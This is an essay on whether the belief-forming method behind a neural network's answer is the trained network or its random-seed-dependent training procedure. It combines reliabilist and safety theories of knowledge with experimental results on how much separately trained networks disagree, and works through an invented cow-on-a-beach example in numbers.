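# Whether a neural network's belief-forming method is the trained network or the training procedure

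## What is a belief-forming method, and why is a network's unclear?

Some theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, judge a belief by how it was formed. A belief-forming method (or process) is whatever takes a believer from an input, such as a glimpse of an animal, to a belief, such as the belief that the animal is a goat. A belief meets these theories' standard if its method yields true beliefs often enough, or robustly enough. The theories are hard to apply to artificial neural networks. A network is produced by a partly random training procedure, which could have produced a network that answers the same question differently. The method behind an answer could therefore be either the trained network or the training procedure, and a correct answer may meet the standard only if the method is the network.

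### A cow on a beach

Developers might train a network to label animals in photographs, repeating the training several times and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes each run's random choices. Some runs yield a sound-feature network, whose answers depend on the animal's shape. Others yield a shortcut network, whose answers depend on the background, so that grass produces the label "cow". Both kinds do equally well when tested on photographs of cows in their usual surroundings. Someone then gives one of the sound-feature networks a photograph of a cow on a beach. It correctly outputs "cow", but a shortcut network would have output something else.

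The example is invented, but part of it has a real precedent. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with near certainty. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. Their main experiment used images from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. A network trained on images from ten camera locations misclassified about 19% of new animal images from those locations and about 41% from locations it had not been trained on. Cropping the images to the animal reduced the error rates to about 8% and 20%. The gap remained with most of the scenery removed, so background is probably not the whole explanation, though it is an obvious part of it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep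 Neural Networks* (2020) notes that if most cows in the training data stand on grassland, detecting grass is a successful strategy.

The camera-trap experiment compared places, not seeds, so it doesn't show that one seed could give the sound feature and another the shortcut. So far, that is only an assumption made for the example.

### What training settles

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run starts from random weights, feeds in labelled photographs a few at a time, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly so that the outputs match the labels better. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the random seed controlled the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Two runs with different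 seeds therefore start from different weights, process the examples in a different order and end with different weights. Their test scores can also differ, and in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) the gap was more than a percentage point for some pairs of seeds.

Developers usually validate a network by keeping some labelled photographs out of training and counting how many the finished network gets right. The score measures how often the network is right on photographs of that sort, but not why. If every cow in the validation photographs stands on grass, a network that relies on grass will give the same answers for those cows as one that relies on shape.

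Once training ends, the weights stay put. The classifier is then an ordinary function that gives the same label every time for the same photograph, and the seed plays no further part. In symbols, with *A* for the learning algorithm, *D* for the training data, *s* for the seed, *w* for the weights, *f* for the network's architecture and *x* for a photograph:

*w* = *A*(*D*, *s*)

answer = *f*(*w*, *x*)

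The trained network is the function *f* with one particular set of weights *w* filled in. The training procedure consists of the architecture, the data, the algorithm and the random draw of the seed *s*. To judge how good the method behind an answer was, we have to vary something and see how the answers turn out. The input *x* should clearly vary, but it is unclear whether *s* should vary too.

### Reliability, safety and sensitivity

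The best-known theory of this kind is process reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Beliefs formed by wishful thinking or guesswork seem unjustified, and these processes often produce false beliefs. Ordinary perception and memory mostly produce true ones. The theory also fits the fact that some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away, and close, unhurried looking is the more reliable process. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability and allowed that a reliable process sometimes produces false beliefs.

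Goldman treats a process as a functional operation, meaning one that maps inputs to outputs. A trained classifier fits this description very well, but so does the training procedure, which maps a seed and a photograph to a label.

The distinction between process tokens and process types helps explain why the definition rules out neither the trained network nor the training procedure. A token is a single episode of forming a belief, such as a network classifying a particular photograph, and the resulting belief is either true or false. A type is a repeatable kind of episode, and only a type can have a property like yielding truth 80% of the time. Each token belongs to many types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman in which Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that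 there is a maple tree near his house. He has used perception, vision, and visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and these types may well differ in reliability. Goldman had already noticed that if a type is so narrow that it has only one instance, it is either always right or always wrong, whatever the quality of the thinking. The problem of saying which type's reliability counts is called the generality problem, and philosophers have offered several competing solutions.

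The phrase "tends to produce" is ambiguous in a second way. It could refer to how often the process actually yields true beliefs, or to how often it would do so in realistic circumstances that never come about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a man born blind who is given perfect eyesight by surgery. He wakes, mistakes a lifelike stuffed cat for a real one, and dies of fright. His vision produced only one belief, which was false, yet it would be odd to call his vision unreliable. Goldman left the choice between the two readings open because he thought the everyday notion of justification was vague on this point.

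Other theories replace the success rate with a safety condition. A belief is safe if a belief formed by the same method could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as its main defenders and explains the condition with a case from Bertrand Russell. A person reads a clock and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she had looked a few minutes earlier or later, reading the same clock would have given her a false belief, so she does not know the time.

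A belief is sensitive if the believer would not hold it by the same method were the proposition false. Robert Nozick made sensitivity a condition on knowledge in 1981, and he included the method because of a case discussed in Zhao's *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (2025). A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her relatives would tell her he was fine, and she would believe them. She surely knows that he is well, and the method clause preserves this result because believing her eyes and believing her relatives are different methods.

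The clause raises the generality problem. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, points out that Nozick gave no principled way to say what the grandmother's method is. It might be eyesight, looking at her grandson, or looking at objects about twenty feet away. A very narrow choice defeats the purpose. If her method is "watching him zip around", then he is zipping around whenever she uses it, ill or not, so she cannot tell from her evidence whether he is ill.

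### Two candidates for the method

On the fixed-network view, the method is the trained network, so the weights stay fixed and only the photographs vary. The network in the example depends on shape, so it does well on other cows on other beaches, which makes its answer look reliable. It would also have labelled a slightly different photograph of this cow "cow", which makes the answer look safe.

On the training-procedure view, the method is, or includes, the training procedure, so we must also consider the networks it would produce from other seeds. Suppose that a large share of seeds lead to shortcut networks. The procedure then yields many wrong labels for animals outside their usual surroundings, and this label was right because training happened to use a good seed, which nothing about the task favoured over the others. The same answer now looks unreliable and unsafe.

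I have to say "looks" — or rather, anyone stating these verdicts has to — because each depends on further choices.

Reliabilism requires choosing the range of photographs over which to measure reliability. If the relevant type is labelling photographs of cows, and nearly all of those show a cow on grass, both kinds of network do well. The training procedure is then reliable too, and the label for the cow on the beach might count as justified whether the method is the trained network or the training procedure. The two views disagree when the relevant type is something like labelling animals in unusual places.

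Whether an answer is safe depends on which errors count. A shortcut network given the beach photograph would output some label other than "cow", perhaps "seal", so its error would be about a different proposition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson's version of safety counts such errors if the same method produces them, while Sosa's counts only false beliefs in the same proposition. The training-procedure view therefore makes the answer unsafe on Williamson's version, but not obviously unsafe on Sosa's.

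For this photograph, sensitivity hardly separates the two views. If the animal had been a horse, the sound-feature network would have output "horse". A shortcut network would also not have output "cow", because there is no grass in the picture. In a photograph of a field, though, the shortcut network would still output "cow" if the animal were a horse.

The main support for the fixed-network view is causal. The seed had its effect before anyone took the photograph, and only this set of weights turned this image into this label. The training-procedure view draws on the idea that the developers were lucky, since they could not have learned from their validation score which kind of network they had. But Goldman held that a belief can be justified without the believer knowing that it is, so ignorance of a network's quality does not by itself make its answers unjustified. A defender of the training-procedure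 view has to argue that the luck lies in the process, or in how easily the developers could have used another seed, and not merely in what they could find out.

### The model's belief and the user's

When a network outputs the label "cow", the belief being assessed may be the model's or that of a person who reads the label and believes it. The person clearly has a belief to assess. The question about the model's own belief arises only if a neural network has beliefs at all, which is a separate dispute. Here it is assumed without argument that it does, though an animal classifier is not even a promising candidate.

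Juan Durán has developed computational reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of science about when a person is justified in believing a computer's output. *Grounds for trust* (2019) adopts Goldman's process reliabilism but restricts it to computational processes. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) discusses the theory as a ground for believing the outputs of deep neural networks. In the version in *Beyond transparency* (2025), a person is justified in believing an output if the algorithm is reliable. "Algorithm" is ambiguous here, because it fits the trained network and the learning algorithm about equally well.

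The two works also differ over what reliability is. *Beyond transparency* prefers to treat it as a propensity, meaning how an algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, whereas *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* describes the theory as frequentist. The difference matters for a network because a frequency counts actual outputs, and seeds that nobody ran have none. A propensity ranges over cases that might have occurred, so someone has to decide whether a different seed is one of them.

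It is also unclear where the person's process begins. Goldman, with some hesitation, restricted belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system. Under that restriction, the user's process is reading a label and trusting it, and the network is part of the environment. Sanford Goldberg rejects the restriction for testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that whether a hearer's belief is justified depends partly on the reliability of the speaker's own cognitive processes. His argument concerns human speakers, but if it extends to networks, whether the user's belief is justified depends partly on which method produced the label.

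Even then, the two beliefs can be formed by different methods. An app's developers might retrain its network every month with a new seed and replace the old one. A tourist who believes whatever label the app displays uses a method that spans many trained networks, some of them shortcut networks, even if the method behind each label is one fixed network. A zoologist who has tested this month's network on beach photographs, and keeps using that copy, relies on a narrower and probably better method. If both read the same correct label for the same cow, from the same weights, the zoologist's belief may still be the only justified one.

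## How differently do networks from one training procedure behave?

The cow example is based on the assumption that changing the seed can change whether a network depends on shape or on grass. Researchers have tested similar assumptions by running one training procedure many times and comparing the resulting networks. On inputs like those in the training data, the networks usually have almost the same accuracy, though they disagree about many individual inputs. On unusual inputs, even their accuracy can differ greatly. Most of the evidence comes from networks far smaller than today's leading language models.

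### One hundred copies of BERT

The closest real match to the cow example uses sentences instead of photographs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times, which means they trained it further on a narrower task. All the runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

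The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies were trained on examples from a dataset called MNLI, and they scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 MNLI examples kept out of training. On average, two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time. There were 6,526 examples that every copy got right and 526 that every copy got wrong.

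McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shallow rules of thumb. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. The rule fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' scores ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On another type, which included a prepositional phrase, scores ranged from 4% to 76%.

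A copy could do well on the swapped pairs by rarely answering "implies". But every copy was right at least 93% of the time on pairs with shared words where the first sentence does imply the second, so the better copies must have been using something about the grammar. They weren't using it very well, since 66% is only modestly better than the 50% that guessing would score on HANS. The scores were also spread over a wide range, so "sound-feature network" and "shortcut network" are better seen here as the ends of a scale.

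There is still some evidence that the copies form two distinct groups. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, and researchers often picture the possible weights as a landscape whose height is the loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues sorted the same 100 copies by the basin of this landscape each ended up in. This produced essentially the same groups as sorting them by their HANS scores on word overlap. Copies that used syntax were in a different basin from copies that treated a sentence more like a bag of words.

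Some failures didn't depend on the run. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor", the copies nearly always accepted "The student stopped the doctor", and none scored above 4% on pairs of this type. The method is unreliable for such pairs on both the fixed-network view and the training-procedure view, so the choice between them makes little difference here.

McCoy and colleagues contrast their result with human language learning, in which people reach similar grammatical generalisations despite hearing very different sentences as children. They also suspect that the copies would have varied even more if BERT itself had been trained from scratch each time.

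### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which network the developers get.

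Underspecification differs from cases where a shortcut improves the validation score. In one set of photographs of skin lesions, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions that they judged cancerous. The marks carried information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image might lack, so the best-scoring network would have to use them, and we should expect every successful run to learn to do so. Underspecification arises when the reliable feature is already enough to get the answers right, as shape would be if every cow in the training photographs were clearly visible. Runs can then differ in which feature they use, and the two views of the method can disagree only when runs differ in this way.

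D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a bigger network already trained on a much larger collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times. They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on two harder sets: ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

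| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation made the spread between ResNet-50 runs well over ten times larger than usual, while a change in brightness only about tripled it. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its runs differed more than ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast. A network's score on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its score on corrupted ones.

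Average accuracy hides much of the disagreement. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. The figures for BiT were 6% and 25%. Both labels were probably wrong in many of these cases, since ResNet-50 got only about a quarter of the ObjectNet photographs right. The disagreement rate therefore overstates how often one run is right and the other is wrong.

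The medical results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their initial weights at the fine-tuning stage, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. There were only 287 such images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for this difference still found the extra variation significant (p = 0.007). Ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain this for three of the four skin types the researchers checked, and they call the analysis exploratory.

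D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the first stage of training, which McCoy and his co-authors had not done. They trained a large version of BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times. On the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a network's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On the task of judging how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They repeated the earlier work on sentence inference and found that the seed used in the first stage of training also affected those results.

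### Why fixing the seed does not fix the network

Two training runs with the same seed often produce different networks, even though the seed is supposed to fix a run's random choices. To find the cause, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 networks for each source. The networks were 14-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories.

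Two networks disagreed about equally often whichever source of randomness varied. They disagreed on 10.7% of the test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of the training data varied, and 10.7% when only data augmentation varied. When everything varied at once, the figure was also 10.7%.

Developers can't set a seed for one of the sources of variation. Most developers train networks on graphics processors, using libraries of fast numerical routines such as cuDNN. These routines can return slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, and the order can change from run to run. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, a 0.003% difference in a single operation's output was enough to make the finished networks disagree on 10.5% of the images. Developers can switch this behaviour off, but doing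 so reduces speed by about 15%.

The formula for training given earlier, *w* = *A*(*D*, *s*), therefore leaves something out. With *h* for the low-level behaviour of the hardware and its software, it should be:

*w* = *A*(*D*, *s*, *h*)

Such tiny causes have large effects because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen switched off all randomness, picked one weight in the first layer, and changed its initial value by the smallest amount the computer could represent. A change of this size would turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, the altered network was 41% accurate and the original 31%. Both ended at about 90%. Yet across 100 runs with a one-bit change of this kind, two networks still disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost exactly as many as when every initial weight was different.

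This explains why all the sources of randomness looked alike. Any change to the weights sets off the same amplification, and its initial size hardly matters. The change can also come after training has started. When the researchers kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let them vary, the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when the runs varied from the start.

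Linear models, which have a single layer, did not show this amplification. Their predictions were identical after a one-bit change because their loss has one lowest point and training always moves toward it. The instability appeared when the researchers added one hidden layer. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reproduces the main result but finds that it depends on how long training lasts.

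Few people would describe a training procedure so narrowly that it yields exactly one network. The description would have to include the seed, the numerical library, the hardware and every bit of every initial weight. It would then pick out the same network as the fixed-network view, and the dispute between the two views would disappear. But the developers' reasons for using a procedure don't favour one value of an initial weight's last bit over another.

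### Variation that leaves accuracy alone

One run can score higher than another on a test set without yielding a better network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that Keller Jordan trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds gave more than 95%. To find out whether those seeds were better, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half, so their lead on the first half was mostly luck with particular images.

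Jordan's explanation uses the across-run accuracy of a question, which is the share of training runs whose network answers it correctly. One CIFAR-10 image had an across-run accuracy of 36.2% and another 60.7%. If errors on the two images are independent, the share of networks that get both right should be 0.362 × 0.607, or about 22.0%. The actual share was 21.8%, so knowing that a network got one image right gave almost no information about whether it would get the other right.

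With *p*ᵢ for the across-run accuracy of image *i*, and *n* for the number of test images, independence implies that the test score varies between runs with

variance = (1/*n*²) × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences in quality between the networks. Jordan used it to estimate that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The figure for a set of 1,000 ImageNet classifiers was nearly the same, 0.034.

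So on familiar kinds of input, a developer who cares about overall accuracy can train once and not worry about the seed. But if 36% of runs get an image right, whether a particular network does so depends on the seed. Anyone judging one particular belief has to account for this variation, even though it nearly vanishes from the average over the whole test.

Among images that between 30% and 40% of the networks label "cat", roughly 30–40% really are cats, according to a regularity that Jordan takes from earlier work. If the regularity held exactly, two networks would disagree about as often as one network errs. Summers and Dinneen's main classifier fits fairly well, with 10.7% disagreement and 10% error. The ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and his co-authors fit less well, with 16% disagreement and 24% error, so different runs often made the same mistake.

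Jordan found two exceptions to the claim that runs are equally good, one of which occurs when the kind of input changes. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings instead of photographs, the estimated standard deviation in real accuracy was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary ImageNet. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. The increase agrees with the results from HANS and ImageNet-C, although Jordan says the reason for it is unknown.

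The other exception is unstable training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset for recognising paraphrases. Real accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so some seeds did produce a better network for the larger model, even on familiar inputs.

How much runs differ also depends on developers' choices. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, doubling the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) from its best value multiplied the variance in real accuracy by about five. Removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training data each lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, but runs without augmentation varied 3.5 times as much as runs with less data. Two procedures can therefore have the same average accuracy but differ in how much an answer depends on the run. Developers can reduce this dependence by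 combining several networks.

### Language models trained from scratch

The experiments so far used image classifiers or fine-tuned copies of BERT. Today's chatbots come from a different kind of language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs of such models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled and split into batches.

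Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The two outliers were 410-million-weight models whose loss had jumped suddenly during training.

Agreement between individual answers was much weaker. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62%. Small models answer many questions badly, so some of this disagreement may come from near-guessing, and models that know more science might disagree less.

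Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, fell to 0.5 by about 10,000 steps, and stayed there until training ended at 143,000 steps. Meanwhile, each model's answers kept getting closer to its own final ones, so the runs were settling on different sets of answers.

For some abilities, runs fall into two groups rather than spreading out gradually. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, a task much like the cow example. The training examples fitted two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English. The other depends on word order, for example by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules turn "The unicorn will dance" into "Will the unicorn dance?" They produce different questions from "The unicorn that can sing will dance",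 where the first auxiliary is "can" but the main one is "will".

The researchers used 80 seeds for each version of the experiment and tested the models on sentences that distinguish the two rules. With six-layer models and training text that mostly favoured the correct rule, most models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Some models learned the wrong rule even when all the relevant training text favoured the correct one. Three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%, apparently because the models were too small to learn either rule properly.

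This is the clearest evidence that one training procedure can produce both networks that rely on sound features and networks that rely on shortcuts. However, the models were tiny, the sentences were artificial, and the researchers deliberately made the training data ambiguous.

They also ran an experiment closer to current practice, using Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones and continued training, once for each of 80 seeds. The training text mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, the runs of the model with half a billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it never learned to give its answers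 in the required form. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored at least 25% with every seed.

The split therefore mostly concerned whether a model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions, and is weak evidence of what it knew. The improvement with size still matters. When Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks at each size to add long numbers, the share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. A much smaller network trained from a favorable random seed may already have an ability that seems to appear suddenly at a certain size.

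In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an ability that becomes stable across seeds in larger models. They used ten seeds at each of the same five sizes of Pythia, the model family behind *PolyPythias*. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8 again. Among the smaller models, some seeds never learned to do this, but at 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten did. When they learned it still varied by seed, so stopping training early could have left only some runs with the ability.

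Baherwani and colleagues attributed the ability's sudden appearance to attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. Just before a model learned the task, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly. Just after, some focused on the preceding item and others on the item to be copied. When the researchers inserted the later attention patterns into the earlier version of the network, most of the ability appeared at once. Chance seems to affect when these patterns develop in a training run and, in a small model, whether they develop at all.

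When all ten runs answer a question correctly, the seed didn't change the answer, but it may still affect how the network reaches it. A model could also arrive at 9 by counting, so ten identical answers don't prove that ten networks work in the same way.

### What nobody has measured in the largest models

None of these experiments repeats the full training of a model as large as today's leading commercial systems. The largest fully repeated runs that these papers report or describe come from a 2024 study by Madaan and others, who trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model ten times. According to van der Wal and colleagues, those runs used 210 billion pieces of text, and the intermediate versions of the models are not public. The *PolyPythias* models stop at 410 million weights because larger ones would have cost too much, and Zhao and colleagues also call training large models with many seeds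 prohibitively expensive.

So if a leading chatbot answers a hard question correctly, we can't estimate from these experiments, even roughly, what fraction of other runs of its training procedure would have done so too.

Extrapolating from the smaller models is risky because the evidence conflicts. Larger models learned the repeated sequence and the exam format more reliably, which suggests that the seed matters less as models grow. But the larger BERT was much less stable than the smaller one in Jordan's fine-tuning runs, and the BiT networks still varied on corrupted images despite their size and huge training set. Growth plausibly makes easy abilities stable and moves the variation to harder questions, but no experiment described here tests that. Agreement between runs about particular facts may follow a different pattern.

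Commercial language models also go through several stages of training, and each can add variation. After learning to predict text, they usually go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model learns partly from its own outputs, a small early difference could change the later training data as well as the weights. Summers and Dinneen note that reinforcement learning researchers already saw this kind of randomness as a serious obstacle to reproducing results. The studies they cite on this point predate today's chatbots and don't show how much the final stages of training add to the differences among the large language models that one procedure could produce.

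## How does the choice of method change the measured reliability?

Even without measurements from the largest models, invented numbers can show how much the measured reliability depends on the choice of method. In the cow example, the method behind a single correct label can be 98%, 91.3% or 30.8% reliable, depending on which networks and photographs the average includes.

### A table of runs and questions

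Picture a table with one row for each training run and one column for each question. Each cell records whether that run's network answers that question correctly. A tiny version, with three runs and four photographs, might look like this:

| | Cow in a meadow | Camel in a desert | Seal on a beach | Cow on a beach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | right | right | right | right | 100% |
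| Run 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Run 3 | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| Average | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 75% |

Each row's average is one network's reliability, each column's average is the across-run accuracy for one question, and the average of the whole table is the training procedure's reliability. Run 1's label for the cow on the beach comes from a method that was right every time if the method is the trained network, but 75% of the time if it is the training procedure. Only one run in three got this photograph right.

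A realistic table needs weights, because some photographs and some training outcomes are more likely than others. It would also be almost empty, because developers who train one network and test it on a few thousand photographs fill in only part of one row. The other rows would hold the answers that networks from other training runs would have given, so the procedure's reliability is mostly a propensity rather than a frequency.

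### The cow example in numbers

Suppose each run has a 30% chance of producing a sound-feature network and otherwise produces a shortcut network. Of the photographs that people give the finished network, 90% are typical, with the animal in its usual surroundings, and 10% are atypical. Sound-feature networks are right on 98% of each kind. Shortcut networks are right on 98% of typical photographs and 2% of atypical ones. The developers' training and validation photographs are all typical, so every network scores 98% on validation.

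A shortcut network's overall reliability is then

(0.9 × 0.98) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.884

and the procedure's is

(0.3 × 0.98) + (0.7 × 0.884) = 0.9128.

On atypical photographs alone, the average across-run accuracy is

(0.3 × 0.98) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 0.308.

| | Typical photographs | Atypical photographs | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-feature network | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Shortcut network | 98% | 2% | 88.4% |
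| Training procedure | 98% | 30.8% | 91.3% |

For a typical photograph, the chance of a correct label is the same whichever kind of network the developers got. A correct label looks lucky across runs only when the two features don't appear together, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach. A shortcut network's correct label for a cow on grass may still be lucky because the cow could have been standing somewhere else, but that luck comes from the photograph, not the seed.

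The correct answers that look luckiest are also the best evidence that a network is a sound-feature one. The chance of this is 30% before anyone sees the network's answers. If the network labels an atypical photograph correctly, the chance rises to 0.294/0.308, or about 95%. A correct label for a typical photograph leaves it at 30%. The correct label for the beach photograph therefore gives the developers a reason to trust their network that the validation score did not, even if they were lucky to get that network.

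How far apart the two views are depends heavily on the photographs. The gap between a sound-feature network's reliability and the procedure's is

(share of shortcut runs) × (share of atypical photographs) × 0.96,

where 0.96 is the difference between 98% and 2%. With one atypical photograph in ten, the gap is 6.7 percentage points. With one in a hundred it would be 0.7 points, too small to matter for most purposes, and if half the photographs were atypical it would be 33.6 points.

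Philosophers who write about machine learning have mostly discussed which photographs should count. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that, for someone who relies on a model, the probability of forming a true belief equals the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. That formula holds the model fixed and varies the situations, so it describes a row of the table. Stefan Buijsman has proposed measuring reliability over a local range of circumstances similar to the actual one. According to Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning*, he wants the range to be large enough to rule out an accidental connection between input and output. If the local range for the beach photograph is animals in odd places, the sound-feature network scores 98% and the procedure 30.8%. Using a local range makes the choice between network and procedure matter more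 in this case, but leaves open whether other seeds count as similar circumstances.

The verdict also depends on how reliable a method must be to justify a belief. *Beyond transparency* counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. The sound-feature network, the shortcut network and the training procedure all meet that standard across all the photographs. If the threshold is 95%, only the sound-feature network meets it.

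At a threshold of 90%, the procedure passes with 91.3% and the shortcut network fails with 88.4%, so the shortcut network's labels are justified on the training-procedure view and unjustified on the fixed-network view. The training-procedure view is not simply stricter, because it gives every network from the same procedure the same score, which rates the more reliable networks lower and the less reliable ones higher than the fixed-network view does. A defender of the training-procedure view has to accept that a network that relies on grass gets credit for other networks that rely on shape.

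### Five candidates for the method

The belief-forming method could also be something narrower than the trained network, and the training procedure can be described in more than one way.

| Candidate method | What varies |
|---|---|
| One internal computation | Only the questions that set off that computation |
| Trained network | All the relevant questions |
| Trained network with random sampling of outputs | The questions and the random choice of output |
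| Training procedure with fixed data | The questions, the seed and the low-level behaviour of the hardware |
| Training procedure with fresh data | All of these and the training examples |

A single network may use different computations for different inputs. Suppose a network identifies animals in photographs. In 60% of the photographs the animal is large and clear, and the network relies on its shape and is right 99% of the time. In the rest, it relies on the background and is right 85% of the time. The network's overall reliability is 93.4%, but neither computation has that reliability. If the method is the computation, a label based on shape is 99% reliable and a label based on the background is 85% reliable.

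People sometimes already judge networks this way. Grote and colleagues discuss a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies partly by whether there was snow in the background. They call it unreliable, whatever its score, because it relied on the wrong features. But finding out which computation produced an answer is hard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability experiment on the inside of a network to work out how it produces its outputs, but Grote and colleagues warn that this research is too young to settle questions of reliability soon.

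Random sampling matters mainly for language models. A chatbot's fixed weights give each possible next piece of text a probability, and the system usually draws one at random. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%, the cell for that question holds 0.8 instead of "right" or "wrong". If the operator then sets the system to always pick the most likely option, the cell becomes 1, although the weights haven't changed. So even a defender of the fixed-network view has to say whether the sampling rule is part of the method. It probably should be, since users get the sampled answers.

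When the data is fixed, the rows of the table differ only in the seed and in tiny hardware effects that the seed doesn't control. The 30% in the cow example is for fixed data. McCoy, D'Amour, van der Wal and their colleagues also kept the data fixed, so their results measure only part of the variation that fresh data would produce.

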